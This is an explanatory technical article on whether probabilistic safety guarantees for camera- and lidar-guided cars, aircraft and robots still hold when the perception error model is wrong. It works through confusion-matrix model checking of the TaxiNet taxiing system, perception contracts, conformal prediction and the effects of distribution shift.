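# Do closed-loop probabilistic safety guarantees survive when the perception error model is wrong?

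## The control loop, the perception error model and the guarantee

Many robots, cars and aircraft steer using neural networks that interpret camera images or lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses. These networks make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that will cause them. Engineers who want to bound the risk of an accident therefore measure how often the network's output is wrong, and in what circumstances, and use those frequencies to calculate how often the whole machine will fail.

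There are three main ways to derive a safety guarantee from a perception error model. Probabilistic model checking computes the chance of failure from a table of error rates. A perception contract specifies, for each true situation, how far the network's output may deviate before the machine becomes unsafe. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin that will contain a new error with a chosen probability. In each case the bound holds only if the statistical description of the errors is right, which involves several separate assumptions. The example of a car that must brake for an obstacle illustrates them.

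### Four maps

In a closed loop, a machine senses its surroundings, estimates its state, acts on the estimate, and thereby changes what it senses next. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop as four functions that run in turn at every time step $t$:

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

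For the braking car, the true state $s_t$ is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. Sensing, $g$, produces an image $o_t$ from $s_t$ and $e_t$, where $e_t$ is everything else in the scene, such as the light, the rain and the colour of the obstacle. Perception, $h$, is the neural network that turns the image into an estimate $\hat{s}_t$, which here is either "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Control, $\pi$, turns the estimate into a braking command $u_t$. Dynamics, $f$, is the physics that determines the car's next speed and distance.

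*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies this car. The controller applies no braking, light braking or full braking depending on how soon the car would hit the obstacle, and it never brakes when the network detects nothing. At each time step, the distance to the obstacle falls by the speed times the length of the step, and the speed falls by the braking deceleration times the length of the step. At 20 metres per second, with images a tenth of a second apart, the car travels two metres without braking each time the network misses the obstacle in an image.

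The designer knows the formulas for control and dynamics. Sensing and perception are harder to model, since $g$ would have to describe how a street becomes pixels and $h$ is a large network that no one can summarise in an equation. The model represents randomness only through $e_t$. The network itself is deterministic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong, and defines the failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs on which the network errs. A miss rate of 10% therefore depends on both the network and the distribution of images it receives, and can change with that distribution even if the network's weights stay the same.

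### The perception error model

Because $g$ and $h$ are hard to analyze, engineers replace the pair with a perception error model. This is a statistical description of how a perception system's estimates differ from the truth, as a function of the true state. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it as an approximation to sensing and perception combined that takes in the true world and outputs the true world plus an error, with no images involved. They wanted to test driving software in simulation without having to simulate cameras and lidars faithfully, and the same simplification makes mathematical analysis possible.

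A perception system can miss an object, report one that is not there, misclassify an object, misjudge its position or size, or lose track of it after a while. Few analyses model all of these errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections and measurement noise. For the braking car, only missed detections matter, so the model reduces to a miss rate, which may vary with distance. In one experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues replace the network with a random draw that detects the obstacle with a probability of about 95% at 5 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 5% at 65 metres.

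### System risk and the conditional guarantee

System risk is the probability that a run of the whole closed loop violates a stated safety requirement. It differs from the error rate because many errors do no harm. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, give the example of a car that overlooks the vehicle in front while that vehicle is pulling away. They estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. This assumes that errors are no more frequent in dangerous situations than in safe ones.

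One can also measure system risk directly by running the system and counting crashes. Cleaveland and colleagues did this in a driving simulator with a real object detector, a starting distance of 50 metres and a starting speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, which puts the risk between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. Counting works well when crashes are this frequent. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, 500 runs would almost certainly contain no crashes, and a tester would need several hundred thousand runs to see a handful. This is the practical reason for calculating the risk from an error model.

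The result of the calculation is a conditional guarantee, a bound on system risk that holds if the stated premises, including the perception error model, are true. In its general form:

$$\text{if the model is right, then } \Pr(\text{a run is unsafe}) \le \beta$$

"Right" can mean that one set of error rates is exactly true, or that the true rates lie within a range the model allows. A wider range is more likely to contain the true rates, but it usually makes $\beta$ larger because the bound must cover the worst case in the range. If the true rates lie outside the range, the conditional statement remains valid but doesn't bound the actual risk, which may be lower than $\beta$ or much higher.

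### A car with five chances

Suppose the car is safe if the network detects the obstacle in at least one of the last five frames (single images) before it is too late to stop. The network misses the obstacle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely, then the risk per encounter is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

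or 1 in 100,000.

The numbers are invented, but real safety analyses have the same structure. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) considered a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour, with a lidar detector running at ten frames per second. Using physics and simulation, they found that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, causes a crash in the worst case. The car also had a tracker, which remembers objects from frame to frame and drops one only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector had to miss 14 times in all. They assumed that misses were independent, used 6.7% as a cautious estimate of the miss rate, and obtained a probability of 1.15 in 100,000 for approaches in uncrowded scenes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same case, with the same nine misses and five more.

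Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a no-entry sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. If each image has a 10% chance of a miss and misses are independent, the system fails to confirm the sign about 5 times in 100,000, below the 20 in 100,000 that the aircraft's safety assessment allows.

The risk per hour depends on the risk per encounter and the number of encounters per hour. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that the car encounters a stopped car at every intersection, and that there is an intersection every 500 metres. At 40 kilometres an hour, that makes 80 encounters an hour, so a car that fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters would fail about once in 1,250 hours. Oboril and colleagues put the human average at one severe accident in 100,000 hours. Not every failure to brake causes a severe accident,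 but the baseline of 1 in 100,000 is a convenient figure for arithmetic and should not be taken as an acceptable level of safety.

The example can also be written as a Markov chain, a model in which the next state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Here the state is the number of frames left while the obstacle is still undetected. From "five left" the car moves to "detected" with probability 0.9 and to "four left" with probability 0.1, and so on down to "one left", from which it moves to "crash" with probability 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities along the path from "five left" to "crash" gives 1 in 100,000 again. How the car reached "three left" does not affect what happens next, unless the modeller adds that history to the state.

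### What the probability ranges over

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a proportion of runs, meaning that about one in every 100,000 approaches to an obstacle ends in a crash. Published guarantees often contain two other probabilities that refer to different things, and the three are easy to confuse.

Engineers do not know the miss rate. They estimate it from calibration data: labelled cases, kept out of the network's training, from which they compute error rates or margins. If the true rate is 10%, then 200 independent frames will contain about 20 misses, but 14 would not be surprising, and a team that counted 14 would believe in a rate of 7%. Hence a second probability, which ranges over draws of the calibration data. Peper and colleagues nest the two:

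$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

In one of the tests, a simulated vehicle has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. From the starting corner, the result is $1-\beta = 0.69$ with $\alpha = 0.05$. The claim is that at least 69% of runs succeed, and the procedure that produces such claims goes wrong for at most 5% of the data sets it might have received. A very small $\beta$ does not make up for a larger $\alpha$, because nothing limits the risk of failure in the cases where the claim is false. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure probability guarantees only that the failure probability over data and runs together is at most 5.001%.

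Conformal prediction usually merges the two ranges. Its basic guarantee is about coverage, the probability that the truth lies inside the margin or set the method reports. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes this probability jointly over the calibration data and the new case. Coverage of 90% is then an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, and coverage with the set actually collected may be lower.

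The third range is the environment. Light and weather vary from frame to frame within a run, but the calculation assumes that they always come from the same distribution, such as that of one small city in summer. Another city has a different distribution, so Peper and colleagues collect fresh data there and compute $1-\gamma$, a degree of belief that the new environment still falls within the old model. It is not a frequency, because the environments are not sampled at random, and it can be by far the weakest of the three numbers. In four trials of the waypoint test where the environment had not changed, $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78.

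### Exchangeability, distribution shift and distance

An error rate measured on old cases carries over to new ones only under an assumption that links the two. A familiar assumption is that all cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Exchangeability is weaker, requiring only that shuffling the calibration and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Suppose two frames are drawn at random, without replacement, from ten frames that include exactly one miss. The order "miss, then hit" has probability 1/10 × 9/9 = 0.1, and "hit, then miss" has probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 0.1. The two frames are exchangeable because their order makes no difference, but they are not independent, because after the one miss there cannot be another. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) treats exchangeability as the method's basic model, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal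 Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it as the fundamental property the method requires. The successive frames of a single approach are generally not exchangeable. For example, a network that misses more at long range produces its misses early in the approach, and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

Distribution shift is a difference between the probabilities that produced the data and those that hold in deployment. Suppose the network misses 5% of frames by day and 55% by night. If a tenth of the data were collected at night, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, as in the braking example. If the car spends half its driving time at night in deployment, the rate is 30%.

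Total variation distance measures the size of such a shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, the share of night frames rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the distance is 0.4, and no event's probability can change by more than that. The miss rate changed by 0.2. The measure is coarse for rare events. A distance of 0.01 hardly matters for an event that happens half the time, but it is a thousand times the baseline risk of 1 in 100,000.

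### The premises behind 1 in 100,000

The multiplication that produced the baseline rests on five premises.

1. The rate is correct. The network really misses 10% of frames, and not 20%, which would raise the risk to 32 in 100,000.

2. The rate is the same throughout each modelled state. The example has a single state for all distances and all weathers. Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distance into short stretches, and even then, they point out, the average over a stretch need not hold at every point within it.

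3. Misses are independent. If whatever hides the obstacle in one frame hides it in all five, the risk is 10%. Salay and colleagues expect something close to this for cars of unusual appearance. Pai concedes that successive video images are correlated, and uses the independent calculation only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify on correlated data. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection did.

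4. Braking does not change what the network sees. Cleaveland and colleagues gathered their error data from a car moving at a steady 6 metres per second and used them to predict the fate of a car that started at 20 and braked. That step is sound only if the miss rate at a given distance is the same in both.

5. Deployment resembles the data. The lidar rates of Salay and colleagues come from clear summer days in and around Karlsruhe, and they carry over to a winter night only if the detector happens to err as often there. Pai adds that even in one place the mix of inputs may drift over time, so that a miss rate is constant only for as long as the conditions behind it are.

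## Probabilistic model checking with a measured table of errors

The Markov chain for the braking car has one error rate and one way to fail. Probabilistic model checking extends the same calculation to systems with many states and many kinds of error. An engineer describes the whole loop as a Markov chain and writes a safety requirement, and a program such as PRISM computes the probability that the chain violates it.

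Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a chain by replacing the camera and the neural network with tables of measured error rates. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. For safety, the plane must stay within 8 metres of the line, or it leaves the taxiway. Its heading must also stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction, because the plane would be difficult to manoeuvre at a larger angle.

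### Counting the errors

The method needs a finite set of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the 16 metres of permitted positions into five 3.2-metre strips and the permitted headings into three bands. "Straight" covers headings within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line, and "left" and "right" cover the rest, up to 35 degrees. They sorted the network's estimates into the same bins and counted an estimate as an error only if it fell in a different bin from the true value. A heading estimate can therefore be 20 degrees off without counting as an error, while a one-degree error across a boundary counts.

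They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and filled in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reported each possible estimate for each true state. These are the counts for heading, with their shares of each row:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
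| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The shares serve as the probabilities in the model. If $C[s,\hat{s}]$ is the number of images with true state $s$ that the network assigned to $\hat{s}$, then the probability of that estimate is

$$\alpha(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{C[s,\hat{s}]}{\sum_{s'} C[s,s']}$$

For example, the network misread 91 of the 2,101 images with a left heading as straight, a rate of 0.043. Because each count is divided by its row's total, the rates do not depend on how many images of each heading the data set contains. The rates may still be wrong if the images in a row do not resemble those the plane will see at that heading.

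A second table, with five rows, covers position. The network put 62% of the images in the correct strip, but only 101 of the 398 images from the leftmost strip. It did best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from planes following it. Using two tables treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table would be more precise. It would have 225 cells to fill from the same images, compared with 34 in the two separate tables combined.

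### From the table to a probability of failure

The controller follows fixed rules, such as turning right when the plane appears to be on the centre line and heading left. The dynamics are just as simple. A turn changes the heading by one band, and a plane that ends a time step at an angle has moved one strip sideways. To find the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, one adds up the probabilities of all the estimates that would make the controller steer the plane there:

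$$P(s,s') = \sum_{\hat{s}\,:\,f(s,\pi(\hat{s}))=s'} \alpha(s,\hat{s})$$

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives an algorithm for this construction. The paper proves that the chain satisfies a requirement with the same probability as the system it describes, provided that perception errors are the only source of randomness and the confusion matrix gives their true probabilities.

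Suppose the plane is on the centre line and heading straight. The network places it in the centre strip with probability 0.842 and classifies its heading as left with probability 0.304. Both happen with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, and the controller then turns right, although the plane needs no correction. A few other misclassifications lead to the same command and raise the total probability of an unnecessary right turn to 0.266. The probability of an unnecessary left turn is 0.121, which leaves 0.614 for the correct command.

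A model checker does this for every state and then works backwards from failure. Let $r_n(s)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps from $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. For a safe state, $r_0(s) = 0$ and

$$r_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, r_{n-1}(s')$$

PRISM took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop for a horizon of 30 steps. A short horizon is enough because a separate planner sets waypoints, and the system only steers the plane from one to the next.

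The paper presents the resulting risks as curves, but its appendix prints the full model, which is small enough to work through by hand for a horizon of four steps, or three control actions. Over that horizon, a plane that starts on the centre line and heading straight has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and about a 1.7% chance of turning past 35 degrees.

Almost all of the 1.7% comes from the same pair of errors. The network misreads straight as left, and the controller turns the plane to the right. Then the network misreads right as left, which happens in 10.7% of images where the plane is heading right, and the controller turns the plane further right. This risk can't be inferred from the network's overall heading accuracy of 70%. A developer who wanted to reduce it would start with the 211 images behind the 10.7%. The calculation is also fragile here because the chain draws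 the error for each image independently, while a single lasting cause could produce both misreadings towards the left.

Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as "average-case" rather than "worst-case". The system was at an early stage, and their industrial partner cared more about trends than exact probabilities. The partner began retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices. The researchers did not compare the computed risks with the behaviour of a real or simulated aircraft, and they list validation in simulation as future work.

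### A guard that rejects suspicious images

Some of TaxiNet's mistakes coincide with patterns in the values of its neurons. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images to extract rules that link such patterns to estimates more than 1 metre or 5 degrees off. One rule, which combines eight conditions on neuron values, matched 755 of the images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

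Păsăreanu and colleagues turned the rules with the most matches into a runtime guard, which checks each new image while the plane is moving. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten discarded images in a row, the system stops and hands over to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. They built new confusion matrices from those images alone. The risks in the last two rows below follow from the published models, again for three control actions.

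| | All images | Images that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the correct strip | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading in the correct band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Right heading misread as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Left heading misread as straight | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Risk of leaving the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Risk of turning past 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Accuracy rises by only a few points, but both risks fall by about half because the guard removes more than half of the most dangerous misreadings. It does not reduce some others, such as left misread as straight. The guard also causes a delay whenever the system has to take another image, and adds a small chance that the system gives up. If each new image passes with probability 0.821, independently of the others, the probability of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. Glare that lasted for ten images would make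 giving up far more likely.

### Uncertainty in the measured rates

The rate of 0.043 is an estimate from a limited sample. In *FACT*, Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016) present a tool that carries this uncertainty through to the final result. They warn that model checking can amplify small errors in the rates, because the result depends nonlinearly on those rates.

FACT first derives a formula for the risk in terms of the unknown probabilities. In one example, a request to a software service succeeds with probability $x_1$ and times out with probability $x_2$. After a time-out, the system tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. The probability that the request never succeeds is then

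$$\frac{9x_2}{10x_1 + 9x_2}$$

The tool uses the observed counts to compute a range for each unknown probability, then searches those ranges for the smallest and largest values of the formula. When there are several rows of counts, each row needs a higher confidence level than the final answer. TaxiNet's two tables have eight rows, so a 95% interval for the risk of leaving the taxiway requires a confidence level of $0.95^{1/8}$, or 99.4%, for each row. Multiplying the rows' confidence levels to get 95% requires the rows to be statistically independent. TaxiNet's rows may not be independent, because the position and heading tables count the same images.

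Păsăreanu and colleagues applied FACT to their model with and without the guard. They could not get results beyond a horizon of four steps within their two-hour limit. They also had numerical problems with the probability of giving up after ten rejected images, which is around one in a million. Its confidence intervals should widen as the confidence level rises, but they did not always do so. The researchers suspect that the optimisation software cannot handle such small probabilities. The braking car's baseline risk of 1 in 100,000 is only about ten times larger.

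Even a reliable interval accounts only for sampling error. The study assumes that the "distribution of inputs to the network remains fixed over time" and that the test images are independent draws from that distribution. More images would narrow the interval but would not make these assumptions more likely to hold. Interval Markov decision processes, which let each probability vary within a range and assume the worst case, have the same limitation if the ranges come from the same images.

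### Errors that never occurred in the data

The heading table contains a zero because the network never reported a right heading in 2,101 images of a plane heading left. PRISM treats the probability of this error as exactly zero, so any sequence of events that includes it adds nothing to the computed risk. If every possible accident involved this error, the computed risk would be zero.

A network can make errors that do not appear in a sample. If an error's true rate is $q$, the probability that $n$ independent images contain no example of it is $(1-q)^n$. For 2,101 images and a rate of 0.14%, this probability is 5%. So even if an error never appears in the 2,101 images, we cannot rule out with 95% confidence that the network makes it in about one image in 700.

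The guard provides a second example. Without it, the network placed the plane in the strip just right of centre, when it was actually in the strip just left of centre, in 4 of 2,693 images (0.15%). The network made no such error in the 2,168 images that passed the guard, and the guarded model gives the error a probability of zero. Yet a true rate of 0.14% would still produce no errors in a sample of that size about one time in twenty. The guard may well have made this error rarer, but the data do not show that it eliminated it.

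Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence analysis should include a separate unknown for each error with a count of zero. They left these unknowns out because including them slowed FACT down too much. For the heading requirement at a horizon of three steps, the analysis took 141 seconds with them and 6 seconds without. Including them barely changed the interval in that one case.

Suppose the network did misread left as right in 0.14% of images. The controller would then turn the plane further left, unless the network also placed it left of the centre line. At the published rates, this would add about 0.017 percentage points to the risk of turning past 35 degrees over three control actions, which hardly matters next to 1.7%. But 0.017 percentage points is 17 in 100,000, so in a system that aimed for the braking car's baseline of 1 in 100,000, this one unseen error could exceed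 the whole target many times over. With the other rates unchanged, bringing its possible contribution below 1 in 100,000 would take about 37,000 images of planes heading left with no such error among them. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest instead analysing the network itself to prove that the error cannot occur.

### Designing controllers and dividing the states

The same kind of table can guide the design of a controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that searches for controllers that meet stated requirements despite the measured errors. In one example, a mobile robot may meet another moving vehicle. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or go on. The robot must have at least a 90%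 probability of finishing its journey without a collision, and DeepDECS searches for the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

DeepDECS splits the test data by whether the network's confidence passes a threshold, and makes a confusion matrix for each group. When there was no danger, the network raised an alarm in 5% of the confident cases and 50% of the others. A controller that receives the group along with the prediction can respond differently to confident and unconfident alarms. The method still assumes that the test data represent what the robot will meet. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a follow-up method that computes a new controller during operation, using fresh error measurements when the network changes.

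The computed probability also depends on how an engineer divides the states. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, considered a car that must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise. They tested an object detector on street scenes from a data set it was not trained on. Within 10 metres of the car, it missed 121 of 152 pedestrians. They made a separate confusion matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. At low speeds, these matrices gave a probability of the car meeting its requirements about twice as high as a single matrix for all distances did, although the car and the detector were the same.

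They also changed what counts as an error. A car that stops for one pedestrian will stop for a group, so it is enough to detect that somebody is there. This change raised the computed probability further, but only to about 20% in the slowest case they tested. They attributed this partly to the detector and partly to the lack of tracking between frames. Dividing the data more finely reduces averaging over unlike cases, but leaves fewer images for estimating each rate. The same trade-off applies to weather and lighting, for which *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table for each condition.

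## Perception contracts

A perception contract is a set of permitted estimates for each true state, chosen so that the system stays safe whenever the estimates remain in the set. Unlike model checking, it doesn't need a probability for every error the network might make. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the limit, without knowing how often it is wrong or in which direction.

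### Conformance and correctness

A contract must satisfy two conditions, which *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls conformance and correctness. Let $M(s)$ be the set of estimates the contract permits when the true state is $s$.

Conformance means that the real estimates stay inside the set. In the notation of the four maps, for every state $s$ that the system can reach and every environment $e$ in which it may operate,

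$$h(g(s,e)) \in M(s)$$

Correctness means that the loop stays safe for every estimate in the set, even if the camera and network produce the most harmful one at every step.

The two conditions imply safety by induction over time steps. Let $R_t$ be the set of states that the opponent could bring about after $t$ steps. The real system's starting state belongs to $R_0$. If its state $s_t$ belongs to $R_t$, conformance puts the real estimate in $M(s_t)$, so the opponent could have picked the same estimate. The controller would then have given the same command, and the dynamics would have led to the same next state, which therefore belongs to $R_{t+1}$. The real state is thus in $R_t at every step $t$, and by correctness each $R_t$ contains only safe states. Conformance must hold in every state the system will reach, which requires knowing those states in advance, although Li and colleagues point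 out that a crude overestimate is enough.

It is hard to find a set $M(s)$ that is large enough for the network to conform and small enough for the controller to keep the car safe. If $M(s)$ contains every possible estimate, the network always conforms, but the opponent can crash the car. Shrinking $M(s)$ to only the exact truth makes the car safe, but then no real network conforms.

Software can prove correctness because correctness concerns only the controller and the dynamics, for which the designer has formulas. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explains that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. Engineers can only test the network on labelled images and report the fraction of estimates that fall inside the contract. The rest of this section uses "conformance"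 to mean this measured fraction.

For the braking car, a simple contract requires the network to report "obstacle" in the last frame in which braking can still prevent a crash, and permits either answer before then. The contract is correct because a car that detects the obstacle in that frame can still brake in time. The network conforms in that frame with probability 90%, so the contract bounds the risk at 10%, far above the 1 in 100,000 that came from multiplying five miss rates. The four earlier frames don't lower the bound, because the contract allows the network to miss the obstacle in all of them. But the bound doesn't assume that misses are independent, so it holds even if a single cause hides the obstacle in all five frames. Astorga and colleagues list contracts that cover sequences of frames as future work.

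### Working back from the safety requirement

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives the size of the permitted set from the safety requirement. Its main example is a simulated electric car that must stay in a 4-metre-wide lane. A neural network finds the lane markings in a camera image, and further software estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane.

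The analysis starts from a controller that is safe when it receives the true distance and angle. The proof for that case combines the distance and angle into one number, the tracking error, which never increases from one step to the next. An estimate is therefore acceptable if the controller's response to it does not increase the tracking error.

The method divides distances of up to 1.2 metres and angles of up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 cells. In each cell, a linear function fitted to the network's estimates captures their systematic bias. A solver then finds the estimate closest to the fitted value that would make the controller increase the tracking error. The permitted set is a ball around the fitted value, just small enough to exclude that estimate. No estimate in the ball can therefore make the controller increase the tracking error, and a program that checks the controller's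 actual code confirmed this.

They then measured the fraction of real estimates that fell inside the balls. They call this fraction precision, and it corresponds to conformance. In the finest division, precision exceeded 90% in several cells, but it was close to zero where the car was near the lane centre and parallel to the lane, which is about the safest state a car can be in. Precision is low there because the permitted set shrinks to almost a point, or to nothing. A perfectly centred car has a tracking error of zero, so almost any inexact estimate leads to a steering movement that increases the error.

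The low figures at the centre thus come from a requirement stricter than safety. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the low figures at the centre disappeared. They remained in the cells where the car was far from the centre and pointing outwards, which is actually dangerous.

Conformance also depended on the range of environments. The test images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. When the researchers tested on two-lane roads alone, conformance rose because the network's estimates varied less. They found the same patterns for a farm robot that drives between crop rows 76 centimetres apart, tested in simulated fields of corn at three growth stages and tobacco at two.

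With at least 300 images in each cell, Hsieh and colleagues could be 90% confident that a cell's true conformance was no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured figure. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so among 160 cells, as many as 16 of the lower bounds could be wrong on average. They also warn against reading conformance as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled distances and angles uniformly and a car on the road does not encounter them all equally often.

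Astorga and colleagues replaced the ball, a crude shape for a set of acceptable errors, with decision trees, which combine simple inequalities between the true and estimated values. A learning program proposes a tree that includes all the acceptable estimates in the training data, and a solver looks for a harmful estimate that the tree would also permit. If the solver finds one, the program proposes another tree. They compared the two kinds of contract on the lane-keeping car, using a relaxed requirement that lets the tracking error grow up to a fixed threshold. They called a region of distances and angles safe if all its training images led to acceptable estimates. The percentages are the shares of test images that each contract classified correctly, by including acceptable estimates and excluding harmful ones.

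| | Balls | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Average over safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Worst safe region | 71.4% | 99.0% |
| Average over unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |
| Worst unsafe region | 0% | 72.3% |
| Computing time per region | 5 seconds | 94 seconds |

The program found a tree for 38 of the 40 regions. With the same car and the same network, the choice of requirement again changed how many regions counted as safe, from 22 of the 40 under the strict one to 30 under the relaxed one.

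### Learning the contract and shrinking the environment

Li and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They fitted the permitted set to the network's actual errors, then looked for the environments in which a set of that size keeps the system safe. They applied the method to an aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network locates known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must pass through a series of progressively smaller boxes as it descends. The flights were simulated, but they used the perception software intended for real use.

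The algorithm draws random states and environments and records the estimates. It fits a function for the average estimate in each state, then a ball around that average large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach if the estimates were anywhere inside these balls. If some of those positions lie outside the boxes, it splits the set of starting positions into smaller pieces, drops the environments in which the estimates are worst, and fits a new contract to the rest.

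The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. If $\hat{p}$ is the conformance measured on $n$ samples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true conformance $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Ensuring a gap of at most 1 percentage point with 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. The conformance in new simulated flights is therefore a useful check. In a second simulated case study, a drone had to fly through a sequence of gates.

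| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Conformance on the fitted samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe flights in permitted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

On a scale where 1.0 is normal ambient light, the algorithm excluded many landing conditions below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also excluded a patch of conditions with nearly normal light and the sun at roughly 14 to 23 degrees, where glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the points it needed. With the sun at the same angle and ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the network worked reliably because the sun made up for the dim light. An operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is approved to operate)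 that set separate limits for light and sun angle would therefore either include the glare or exclude safe conditions.

The proof also depended on a narrow range of starting positions, with heights between 118 and 122 metres. When Li and colleagues widened the height range to between 100 and 140 metres, the algorithm returned a set of starting positions and lighting conditions that it predicted would lead to failure. All 30 simulated flights from that set were unsafe.

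*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version of the method to prove that the aircraft converges to within 3.6 metres of its intended path. This version also shrinks the range of environments until the proof succeeds. The paper applies it to simulated images and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

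### What partial conformance guarantees

The proof of safety requires every estimate in a run to conform. Suppose a network conforms in 99% of frames and frames are independent. The probability that 100 frames all conform is $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. In the other 63% of runs, at least one estimate falls outside the permitted set, so the proof no longer covers the run. These runs don't necessarily end in an accident, because the next estimates may correct the mistake before it does harm.

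In the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. Unless these violations were concentrated in a few flights, hardly any landing met the conditions of the proof. Yet all 30 were safe, and 29 stayed within the region that the algorithm had computed. The evidence of safety in this experiment therefore comes from the outcomes of the landings rather than from the proof, and 30 safe landings are too few to rule out a 9.5% risk of an unsafe landing at 95% confidence.

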